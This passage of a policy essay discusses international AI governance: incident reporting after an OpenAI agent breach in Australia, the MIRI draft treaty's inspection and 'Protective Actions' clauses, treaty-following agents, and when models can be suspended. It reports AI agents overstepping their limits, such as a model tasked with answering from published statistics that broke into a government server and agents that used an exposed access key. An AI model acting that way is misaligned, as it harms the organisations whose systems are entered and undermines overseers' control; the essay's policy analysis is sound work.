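Governments may not want the facts published either. A Services Australia official planned to seek OpenAI's agreement not to disclose the breach unless both sides consented. In November the government released a review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A confidential commission would suit such governments, but other countries would learn less from it. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations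 around the world of incidents involving its agents.

Albanese has promised mandatory reporting in Australia and a regulator able to impose large penalties, with a bill due in 2027. The review only asked the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the review set neither a rule nor a start date. If the law passes, it may achieve most of what an international reporting duty would have achieved in this case, since OpenAI wants to do business in Australia. It would be less effective against a developer with no Australian customers or staff, because Australia would need help from that developer's own government.

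### The MIRI draft's answer to delay

The MIRI draft has a much faster dispute procedure than the WTO. A government accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the complaining government can take it to an Executive Council of 15 states and request an inspection. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no vetoes, so any eight members can approve an inspection. The accused government then has 24 hours to admit the inspectors.

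If the council voted within a day, inspectors could arrive about a week after the complaint. If capability doubles every four months, it would grow by about 4 per cent in that week.

The draft sets no deadline for the council to rule on an alleged breach. The inspected government must also approve the inspection team, which could cause delay unless the parties have already agreed on a list of inspectors. A larger problem is that the council consists of governments rather than judges, and they might vote with their allies whatever the inspectors found. The United States and China would be unlikely to let eight other governments decide who may enter their laboratories.

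The draft's most drastic measures are for cases where there may be no time for any procedure. If a government has credible evidence that another state is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty, it may take "Protective Actions". These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force, even in countries that never joined. Such actions are supposed to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the attacker must publish its reasons.

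But the attacker decides for itself whether its evidence is credible, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. If the council finds that the evidence was wrong, it can call for sanctions against the attacker, but it can't undo the damage to the data centre or any deaths.

This follows from MIRI's view that a single superintelligent system would probably kill everyone. If so, no government should wait for a committee while someone finishes building one. A reader who doubts that premise will see a clause that lets one nuclear power bomb another and forbids the victim to retaliate. States outside the treaty would not even have promised not to retaliate. The UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties, allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not obviously an armed attack.

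Another article of the draft contains a better idea for urgent disputes. The new agency's director-general may tighten the compute limit at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council confirms it. Governments could apply the same approach to a disputed release by letting an official order the developer to hold the model back for 30 days while experts examine it.

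International judges can already issue interim orders quickly. In October 2013 the Netherlands asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to order the release of the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship that Russia had seized with its crew. The tribunal ordered their release 32 days later. If AI capability doubles every four months, it grows by about a fifth in 32 days, compared with 13-fold during a 15-month case. Russia refused to take part in the proceedings, freed the crew under its own amnesty and returned the ship the following summer.

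A government could also abuse a temporary hold by complaining just to delay a competitor's product. The MIRI draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. A similar cap on holds would help, as would requiring the complaining government to produce some evidence first.

### Agents built to follow a treaty

Governments might have fewer disputes to settle if AI agents refused to break treaties. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from LawAI, proposes agents that follow their users' instructions unless doing so would violate a chosen treaty. A government could then show its rivals how it had built its agents instead of letting them monitor everything the agents do. The paper covers agents deployed by states but not those of private companies, so the proposal would have needed extending to cover the Medicare case.

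OpenAI's other Australian incidents show how hard it can be to say what a treaty forbids. In New South Wales, a model used a public crime-mapping tool that supplies credentials to visitors' browsers, and received internal settings and job logs. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a health agency's reporting system. According to IT-Online's summary of OpenAI's statement, it was unclear how much of the Victorian material should have been accessible. If a treaty banned "unauthorised access", lawyers could argue for months about whether either case counted, but an agent would have to decide in seconds, and American and Chinese agents might decide differently.

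The paper suggests two solutions. Agents could apply the general rules of interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which are based on the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose. Or governments could write special rules of interpretation for the treaty and create arbitrators or another body to apply them. The general rules do not seem to be enough on their own, because in DS363 American and Chinese lawyers applied them to the four words "sound recording distribution services" and reached opposite conclusions.

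Treaty-following agents would therefore still need a tribunal, but its rulings could take effect unusually fast. Once it decided whether using an exposed key counts as unauthorised access, every government could update its agents within days. A bad ruling would spread just as quickly. Until the tribunal ruled, the safest default would be for agents to refuse doubtful actions, but governments might not want that for agents that gather intelligence or defend networks.

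The agents would also have to obey reliably. OpenAI's model was supposed to answer a question from published statistics but broke into a government server instead. A government that relied on a rival's treaty-following agents would need good evidence that they behave the same way outside tests as in them.

### Which disputes can wait

Dispute procedures suit questions whose answers will still be useful when they arrive. They come too late when someone can do permanent damage first.

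| Question | Would a ruling come in time? |
|---|---|
| Did a developer report an incident late? | Yes, if it kept its records |
| Who pays for a hospital that an agent disabled? | Yes, unless the damage is too great to compensate |
| Does "deployment" include internal use? | Yes for later models, though perhaps not for the one in dispute |
| Was testing adequate for a model on its developer's own servers? | Only if someone can suspend the model during the case |
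| May a developer publish a model that anyone can copy? | No, unless release has to wait for the decision |
| Is a government running a banned training run? | No; it takes an inspection within days |

Combining a general duty with a quick procedure is most promising when a model runs on its developer's own servers. The developer can switch such a model off almost immediately and restore it later, as the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed. A mistaken suspension would cost the developer money but would be easy to reverse. But a model that has already broken into other organisations' computers may have done harm that switching it off can't repair.

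In the two cases where the answer was "no", the agreement needs duties that apply before any dispute begins. For a model that anyone can copy, that duty is the ban on unexamined releases discussed earlier. For a secret training run, inspectors need to have a right of entry already, because a government that is breaking the agreement has an incentive to spend months negotiating over who may enter.
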